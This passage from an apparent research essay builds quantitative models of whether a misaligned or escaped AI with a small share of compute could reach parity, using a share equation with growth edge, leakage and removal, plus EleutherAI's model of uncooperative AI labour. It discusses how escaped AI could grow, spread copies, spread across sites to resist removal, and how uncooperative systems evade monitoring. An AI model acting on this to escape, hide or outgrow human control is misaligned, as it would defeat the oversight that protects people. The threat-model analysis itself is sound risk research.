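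Most of this would apply to a challenger that sold AI work to paying customers. Its rivals would see what sold well and offer it too. It would also lack much of what helped Anthropic grow, including $65 billion from investors in May, $81 billion from selling shares to the public, and sales through all three of the largest cloud platforms.

### Countries that gained on the rest

National economies have much longer records. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, according to Davidson's post for Forethought. Suppose it rose from 1% to 8% over 150 years. The gap ratio would have fallen from 99 to 11.5, which takes an edge of only 0.014 a year. At that edge, going from 1% to parity would take about 320 years. Britain did not keep its edge that long, because other countries built their own factories and railways. It changed the world economy but never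 came close to producing half of world output.

Japan and China grew much faster than that in the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. The edge this gives shrinks as the gap closes. Japan came close to American income per person and then slowed. China had reached a little over a third of the American level by 2022, according to data Davidson shows.

Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers wrote *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014) when many forecasters expected China and India to keep growing at their recent pace. They compared countries' growth in one decade with growth in the next and found correlations of only around 0.2 to 0.3, where 1 would mean the first decade predicts the second perfectly and 0 would mean it doesn't help predict it. Periods when GDP per person grew more than 6% a year typically lasted about nine years, and growth afterwards was usually close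 to the world average of about 2%. They call this *regression to the mean*. An extreme result usually reflects some luck or temporary advantage, so the next result tends to be closer to the average. China was the major exception, with more than three decades of very fast growth.

Forecasters can allow for this by shrinking the observed edge. If the correlation is 0.25 and growth rates vary about as much in both decades, the best guess for a country's edge over the average in the next decade is a quarter of its edge in the last. China's income per person would need one and a half doublings relative to America's to match it, which would take 17 years with an edge of 0.06 a year and 67 years with a quarter of that edge.

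Companies' growth rates also regress toward the average. In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, Louis Chan, Jason Karceski and Josef Lakonishok (2003) followed American companies over several decades and found that long runs of fast earnings growth were about as common as chance would produce. Professional analysts' forecasts of long-term growth were too optimistic and added little predictive power. Earnings are noisier than revenue or chips, so growth in a company's holdings is probably somewhat more predictable. But You and Bye also report that technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue extremely rarely more than double it each year, and they cite an analysis in which growth at software companies typically spikes and then levels off after a year or two.

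OpenAI had such a spike before Anthropic did. Its revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and then threefold in 2024. You and Bye think the boom in coding agents might fade in the same way, unless AI systems can soon do another large category of work. That would start a new burst of growth, which might benefit a different company.

### A virus that kept its edge

The growth edges of virus variants have been much closer to constant. In the American data from Lambrou and colleagues, Delta's eight-week climb from 1% to a majority implies an edge of about 0.08 a day. Projecting that edge forward would have missed the date Delta reached 99% by only two weeks. The same method missed Anthropic's crossing by four months, even though the gap was much smaller.

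Delta's advantage came from mutations that each infection passed on to the next, so Delta spread as well when it was common as when it was rare. Alpha, the older variant, could not acquire those mutations. Both variants were spreading among the same people, so a lockdown or a holiday affected both. Delta also overtook Alpha so quickly that little else had time to change.

Even so, the edge was steady only for a while. Omicron replaced Delta about half a year after Delta took the lead in the United States, and Omicron's edge in England weakened partway through its rise. A variant's growth advantage depends on its competitor and on the conditions, so it has to be measured again whenever either changes.

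### How long an edge has to last

These cases suggest replacing the constant edge with one that fades. Suppose that the edge halves every h years. The total gain over all future years is then limited, and the challenger reaches parity only if

growth edge × h / 0.693 > ln(starting gap ratio)

The left side is the sum of all the future yearly edges. If it is too small, the share levels off below 50%, however long the race goes on. Rearranging the condition gives the shortest *half-life* with which the challenger could catch up:

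| Edge at the start | Half-life needed from a 5.5-fold gap | From 1% | From 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 (a very fast-growing country) | 20 years | 53 years | 80 years |
| 0.29 (quadrupling against tripling) | 4.1 years | 11 years | 17 years |
| 1.08 (Epoch AI's trend for Anthropic and OpenAI) | 13 months | 3.0 years | 4.4 years |
| 4.1 (Anthropic in early 2026) | 3.5 months | 9 months | 14 months |

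So far, the growth edges of Anthropic and of countries have faded much too soon for a 1% holder to overtake, but Delta's lasted long enough. Anthropic's edge of 4.1 had vanished within two quarters. If the correlation of 0.25 between decades reflects steady decay, a country's edge halves about every five years. A country with a 1% share and an edge of 0.06 would need a half-life ten times as long. Delta needed a half-life of about a month, and its edge stayed close to its original strength for at least two months.

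Much of the difference comes from which side grows when somebody copies. When OpenAI built its own coding agent, the new revenue went to OpenAI, so imitation narrowed Anthropic's edge. In the substitutions that Fisher and Pry studied, the newcomer's edge lasted for years because everyone who copied it added to its share. For example, a soap maker who saw that detergent was selling better could start making detergent, but this raised detergent's share of the market.

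A misaligned AI could have an edge of either kind. If it finds a profitable line of work, the majority's companies can enter the same business and keep the income, so that edge should last months or perhaps a few years. If people copy the AI itself, by downloading its weights or installing it in their products, each copy that shares its goals adds to the challenger's side. The AI's willingness to reinvest nearly everything is closer to Delta's mutations, since every copy has it and most of the majority would not want to imitate it. But reinvesting more gives a smaller edge than a burst of new customers, and the thriftiest members of the majority already have that edge.

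An edge can also run out without anyone copying it. Japan used up the stock of foreign technology it could adopt. An AI that grew by finding idle chips, careless sellers or easy victims would use those up too, and faster as it became larger. An estimator should ask what the challenger's growth depends on, and how much of it there is compared with the size of the majority.

### Why famous winners mislead

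All the cases above come from a biased sample, because people write about small holders that became large. Among companies that do little besides develop AI models, You and Bye find that all except Anthropic and OpenAI had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. Several of them also started small and hoped to catch up. Epoch AI's trends exclude them because a company's line begins only once it reaches $1 billion. New virus variants appeared constantly. Health authorities were worried enough about a few, such as Lambda and Mu, to name them, but neither became dominant worldwide.

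People easily forget overtakings that were forecast but never happened. In 1961, Paul Samuelson's widely used textbook *Economics* suggested that Soviet national income might pass America's as early as 1984, or perhaps by 1997. Samuelson put the Soviet economy at about half the size of the American one, so catching up by those dates required one relative doubling, at an edge of 0.02 to 0.03 a year. Soviet growth slowed, later editions moved the date back, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

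Selecting winners also inflates the measured edge, even if every figure is accurate. Suppose 20 companies have the same underlying growth rate, but luck moves each company's actual growth above or below it every year, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the continuous scale. The luckiest company will beat the underlying rate by about 0.93 on average. An analyst who picked that company afterwards would credit it with an edge slightly larger than Anthropic's in 2025, though it had none and its expected edge the next year would be zero. A second year of fast growth, measured after the analyst has chosen the company, is much better evidence of a real edge than the year that drew attention to it.

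The remedy is to choose the sample before looking at the outcome. An analyst could list every company with about 1% of its market in some past year, follow them all for a decade, and count how many reached a 50% share. Regression to the mean suggests that very few would, though the count would depend on the industry and on how narrowly the analyst defined each market.

For a single misaligned AI, that count is the right starting point. If a thousand escaped, the majority would have to worry about the fastest-growing one, so a fast grower picked from a large group would be a less misleading guide. The estimator would still have to separate lasting advantages from luck, because the AI that led after the first year would probably grow more slowly in the second.

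## Adding leakage, removal and uncertainty to the estimate

A challenger's share also changes when resources move between it and the majority. A company may accidentally train a misaligned AI and give it chips, or investigators may find a data centre that the challenger rents and lock it out. When the challenger is small, such transfers can matter more than its growth edge, because even a tiny fraction of the majority's holdings is large compared with 1% or 0.1% of the total.

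### An equation for the share

Let s be the challenger's share. Its change per year is

change in s = edge × s × (1 − s) + leakage × (1 − s) − removal × s

The edge term is the growth that produces the S-shaped curve. Leakage is the fraction of the majority's holdings that passes to the challenger each year by accident, error or theft, so it multiplies the majority's share, 1 − s. Removal is the fraction of the challenger's holdings that the majority finds and takes away each year, so it multiplies s.

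Suppose the growth edge is 0.5, leakage is 0.2% a year and removal is 10% a year. A challenger with a 1% share gains about 0.50 percentage points a year from growth and 0.20 from leakage, and loses 0.10 to removal. With a 0.1% share, it gains only 0.05 points from growth but still 0.20 from leakage.

The equation assumes that the majority keeps the chips it takes. If it destroys them instead, the world total shrinks too, and the challenger's share falls by removal × s × (1 − s), so the estimator can subtract the removal rate from the growth edge. Keeping and destroying the chips have nearly the same effect at a 1% share, but at a 50% share destroying them lowers the challenger's share only half as fast.

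Theft counts as leakage if the amount stolen depends on how careless the majority is. It counts as part of the edge if each of the challenger's agents steals a certain amount per year, because the total stolen then grows with the challenger. Subtracting seizures as removal counts them twice if the challenger's growth rate already includes them as losses.

### What removal does to a growing challenger

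Without leakage, a small share grows only if the edge exceeds the removal rate. If it does, the share levels off at

1 − removal / edge

Ecologists use the same equation for a species that spreads between patches of habitat and sometimes dies out in one. *The dynamics of disease in a metapopulation* explains that the species persists only if it colonises patches faster than it loses them.

To reach parity, the challenger needs an edge of more than twice the removal rate. In the next table, the example challenger starts with 1% and quadruples each year while the majority triples, which gives it an edge of 0.29.

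| Removal per year | Share in the long run | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 16 |
| 5% | 83% | 20 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 15% | 48% | Never |
| 30% | 0 | Never |

The removal rate probably won't stay constant. A larger challenger is easier to notice, but it may also have more money for bribes and more agents working on concealment.

Removal is especially effective against AI agents that can grow in number only when their group is already large. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, the population grows only above about 463 members. By their formula, a 50% higher loss rate would raise that threshold to about 21,000. If the group lost at least as many members per attempt as it gained per success, it would not grow at any size.

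These numbers are invented, and nobody knows where the threshold is for real agents. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks only cover groups of up to 16 agents.

### What leakage does without an edge

If the challenger has no edge, its share settles where the inflow from leakage equals the outflow from removal:

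long-run share = leakage / (leakage + removal)

Suppose 2% of the majority's holdings leak to the challenger each year, and the majority takes back 18% of the challenger's. The challenger's share settles at 2 / (2 + 18), or 10%, because it then gains 2% of the majority's 90% each year and loses 18% of its own 10%, both of which equal 1.8 percentage points. *Evidence That Metapopulation Dynamics Maintain a Species' Range Limit* uses the same formula, with colonisation in place of leakage and extinction in place of removal, to predict how much of its suitable habitat a species occupies.

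The starting share affects only how the share approaches that level. The gap between the two shrinks at a rate equal to leakage plus removal, so here it halves every three and a half years.

| Starting share | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 8.6% | 9.8% |
| 0.1% | 6.4% | 8.7% | 9.8% |
| 1% | 6.7% | 8.8% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 24.7% | 15.4% | 10.7% |

A raid that removed everything the challenger had would set it back only temporarily unless the majority also stopped the leak. Either halving leakage or doubling removal would lower the challenger's long-run share to 5.3%.

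However, leakage of 2% in a single year is a lot. For the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, it would be 400,000 H100-equivalents. If leakage were 0.2% and the removal rate stayed the same, the share would settle at 1.1%.

When the challenger has a growth edge and also gains from leakage, its long-run share is the one at which the growth, leakage and removal terms add up to zero. Removal is 18% throughout this table.

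| Growth edge | Long-run share without leakage | Long-run share with 2% leakage |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 7% |
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 66% |

Leakage makes the most difference when the edge is smaller than the removal rate. It can sustain a challenger that would otherwise shrink to nothing, including one that grows more slowly than the majority. To get from a small share to parity, the challenger needs

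edge > 2 × (removal − leakage)

In this illustration that means an edge above 0.32.

### EleutherAI's model of uncooperative AI

The most detailed published model of this kind is EleutherAI's, released in 2026. Its main author, David Johnston, wanted to forecast whether the AI that builds the next generation of AI will remain mostly cooperative with human oversight.

The model divides the AI labour used to build more AI into two pools. Cooperative labour makes later systems easier to oversee and correct, while uncooperative labour makes them harder. Each kind tends to make the systems it helps build more like itself.

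These pools are kinds of behaviour inside AI development, not the holdings of an escaped AI. EleutherAI measures cooperation task by task, so an AI that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes to both pools. An uncooperative share of 25% doesn't mean some AI controls a quarter of the world's chips or that the uncooperative systems have a common plan. The model is useful here because its structure closely resembles the share equation.

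In the central case, uncooperative labour starts at 5% of the total, because developers' tests and monitoring suggest an observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5% and EleutherAI assumes that they detect half of all misbehaviour. Cooperative and uncooperative labour propagate themselves equally well, partly because of Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption and partly because developers reuse so much of each training process in the next. Leakage, the fraction of cooperative labour's efforts to reproduce itself that accidentally produces uncooperative labour, is 6.2%. Developers have fixed about 28% of misbehaviour, and the fixes stop the same fraction of new uncooperative labour.

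Once human labour is negligible, the leakage formula applies to these numbers. Fixes let through 72% of the 6.2%, so effective leakage is 4.5%. With removal at 28%, the share would settle at 4.5 / (4.5 + 28), or 14%.

EleutherAI's central run settles near 25% instead, for two reasons. First, uncooperative labour develops ways to evade monitoring, and by the end fixes cover only about a fifth of misbehaviour. This alone would raise the share from 14% to about 19%. Second, stopping misbehaviour usually wastes the labour behind it, as when a filter discards a bad output. The central run assumes that 70% of the labour that fixes catch is wasted and 30% becomes cooperative.

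EleutherAI calls any outcome above 10% high-risk, and admits that the exact line is somewhat arbitrary. Changing any one of these parameters would keep the central run below it:

| Parameter | Change that keeps the share below 10% |
|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI | About half the estimate |
| Uncooperative labour's ability to propagate | Less than 0.7 times that of cooperative labour |
| Monitoring | About three times as effective |
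| Speed of fixing known misbehaviour | About six times as fast |

Better monitoring could come from luck or more investment. Faster fixing alone could not bring the uncooperative share much below 8%, because developers can fix only what they have found. Changing its starting value would not improve the central run's long-run outcome, because the share would return to the same path.

EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a summary for general readers, explains that small changes in the other direction lead to a full takeover. It adds that nearly all of today's uncooperative behaviour comes from leakage. The danger should grow once such behaviour can spread by itself.

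EleutherAI drew seven of the parameters at random from wide ranges and ran the model many times to show the uncertainty. The uncooperative share ended below 10% in 35% of runs. This fell to between 20% and 29% of runs when leakage and propagation also fluctuated over time, because a bad period can do permanent damage and a good period adds little lasting safety.

Observed misbehaviour helped to predict the outcome. Of the runs where it was no higher than today's level when AI labour caught up with human labour, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of the runs where it was higher. But for every good path there was a bad one whose rate of observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely, so a low rate could not prove that a path was safe.

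EleutherAI lists many limitations of the model. It treats all misbehaviour as self-propagating, which isn't true today. If only a tenth of it were, the uncooperative share would end near 1.5%. Leakage and propagation stay constant in the main runs, although both could rise as AI improves. Evidence for several of the most important parameters is weak. The model also assumes that cooperative labour is never penalised by mistake, and it leaves out uncooperative AI from cybercrime or cyberwarfare.

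The model is least reliable when the uncooperative share is large. It doesn't account for uncooperative systems attacking cooperative ones, developers running out of capacity to suppress uncooperative systems, or people responding by moving resources from growth to safety. The central result of 25% is in the range where EleutherAI considers the model less informative, so it is better evidence that the share could pass 10% than that it would stop at 25%.

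### Why a faster takeoff follows the same path

EleutherAI avoids forecasting how quickly AI will advance by using the growth of total AI labour as the model's clock. Its equation for the uncooperative share is

change in share per unit of growth = 1.75 × (uncooperative fraction of new labour − current share)

One unit of growth multiplies total AI labour by e, or about 2.718. The factor of 1.75 allows for new systems replacing old ones as well as adding to them.

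Anything that speeds up AI development as a whole multiplies new cooperative and new uncooperative labour by the same factor, so the uncooperative fraction of new labour stays the same. Each doubling of total labour then takes less time but changes the uncooperative share by as much as it would in a slower takeoff.

In the central case, AI labour starts at a fifth of human labour, and the uncooperative share passes 10% when AI labour reaches about ten times human labour. This 50-fold increase takes 5.6 doublings, or 28 months at EleutherAI's central estimate of five months per doubling. If AI labour doubled every month, it would take less than six months. Faster growth also shortens the time for a challenger that grows at a fixed multiple of the majority's rate.

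This compression assumes that oversight speeds up along with everything else. EleutherAI estimates that known kinds of misbehaviour become half as common every four months. If that remained true while AI labour doubled every month instead of every five, developers would fix only a fifth as much per doubling. In the model, full takeover follows if the fix rate falls below its central value. Explosive growth could similarly hurt a majority that relies on courts and human investigators, because its removal rate would stay the same while the challenger's edge rose.

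### The chance of parity by a deadline

The parity formula gives one date for one edge, but real estimates of the edge are very uncertain. Averaging the dates for different edges is a poor way to handle this uncertainty. Suppose a challenger with 1% of resources is equally likely to have an edge of 0.9 or 0.1. Parity takes 5 years in the first case and 46 in the second, so the average of about 26 years is far from both. If the lower edge were 0, the challenger would never reach parity in that case, and the average would be infinite.

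It is better to choose a deadline and report the chance that the challenger reaches parity by then. Without leakage or removal, this is the chance that

edge > ln(starting gap ratio) / deadline

where the edge is the average over the whole period.

Suppose an estimator expects an edge of 0.5 a year, with uncertainty that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The edge then has about a two-thirds chance of being between 0 and 1. To reach parity in five years from a 1% share, the challenger needs an edge of at least 4.60 / 5, or 0.92. That is 0.84 standard deviations above the expected value, so the chance of reaching parity in time is about 20%. From a 0.1% share, the required edge is 6.91 / 5, or 1.38, which is 1.76 standard deviations above the expected value, and the chance falls to about 4%.

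| Deadline | Chance of parity from 1% | Chance of parity from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2% | 0.02% |
| 5 years | 20% | 4% |
| 10 years | 53% | 35% |
| 20 years | 71% | 62% |

There is also a 16% chance that the edge is zero or negative, in which case the challenger never reaches parity.

At the expected edge of 0.5, a tenfold smaller start delays parity by only half, from 9 years to 14. Yet it cuts the chance of parity within five years to a fifth, because so few of the plausible edges are large enough. The spread of the distribution therefore matters as much as its middle:

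| Standard deviation of the edge | Chance within 5 years from 1% | Chance within 5 years from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 4% |
| 1 | 34% | 19% |

An estimator should check whether the high edges are physically possible. If the majority's holdings triple each year, an edge of 1.38 means that the challenger's grow twelvefold each year. If suppliers could never sell the challenger that much, its chance of overtaking from a 0.1% share is zero, whatever the normal distribution implies.

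Uncertainty about the starting share usually matters less. If the 1% could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), the chance of parity within five years rises only from 20% to 22%.

Removal and leakage can change the answer much more. If the majority destroys a fifth of the challenger's holdings each year, the expected edge falls to 0.3 and the chances roughly halve, to 11% for a challenger that starts with a 1% share and 1.5% for one that starts with 0.1%. In the illustration with 2% leakage and 18% removal, the chances are 23% and 19%. These are close because leakage supplies most of what either challenger has after the first year or two.

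Because several quantities are uncertain, simulation is easier than a formula. Each run draws a growth edge, a leakage rate and a removal rate at random from assumed ranges, then follows the share year by year. After a few thousand runs, the fraction that reached the target share by the deadline is the estimated probability. The ranges should be reported with it, so that someone who disagrees about the edge can redo the calculation.

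### How a small holder can die out by chance

All the rates so far are averages, which work well for large holdings. But a very small challenger may lose everything through bad luck before its holdings can compound, even if its average growth rate is high.

Consider a challenger that runs on several separate sites, each of which can lead to new ones or be shut down. If sites succeed and fail independently, the chance that the whole group eventually dies out is

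(loss rate / rate of new sites)^(number of sites at the start)

provided that it opens sites faster than it loses them. The formula comes from the theory of birth and death processes, and *Birth and death processes in phylogenetics and population genetics* gives it for a population of individuals. Both challengers in the next table have an expected growth rate of 0.5 a year.

| New sites per site per year | Losses per site per year | Chance of dying out from 1 site | From 10 sites | From 100 sites |
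|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 5.5 | 5 | 91% | 39% | 0.007% |

The growth rate is therefore not enough to judge a small holder's prospects, and the same is true of a new mutation in biology. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) reviews a classic result about a mutation whose carriers have a small advantage, s, in the average number of surviving offspring. A single new copy escapes early extinction with a probability of only about 2s, so even a mutation with a 5% advantage usually disappears. Doubling the variance in the number of offspring halves this probability.

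A small holder can also grow by luck. If sites are as likely to multiply as to fail, a group that starts with 10 sites has a 10% chance of reaching 100 before it dies out, according to a formula in *Probability, parameters, and duration of immigration and extinction in microbial communities*. A small holder that has grown tenfold may therefore have no growth edge.

The number of chips is a poor guide to the risk of removal. A challenger with 200,000 H100-equivalents in one data centre could lose them all in one raid, while a challenger with a tenth as many spread over 100 sites would be much harder to eliminate. But the sites may not be independent. If they all run the same model, the majority might learn to recognise its traffic and shut them all down in the same week.

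If a challenger has a 60% chance of surviving its early period, and a 20% chance of reaching parity within five years if it survives, the overall chance is 12%. The failure of one escaped AI shouldn't reassure the majority much if more keep escaping. With 20 independent escapes that each have a 10% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 88%.

### Signs that an estimate has gone wrong

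- It gives a date for parity but no probability, or leaves out the majority's growth rate.
- The challenger's share passes 100%, or the challenger buys more chips than the world makes.
- It measures the two sides in different units, or compares one side's total stock with the other's yearly purchases.
- It subtracts annual percentages instead of continuous rates.
- The edge comes from one exceptional quarter, or from a company that someone picked because it had grown fastest.
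- An advantage or a loss appears twice, such as the value of the weights.
- The challenger disappears for good after one raid, although the leak that created it is still open.
- The majority reacts in the same way to a challenger with 0.1% as to one with 40%.
- The economy suddenly grows ten times faster, and nobody has asked what happens to the challenger's growth rate or to the speed of removal.
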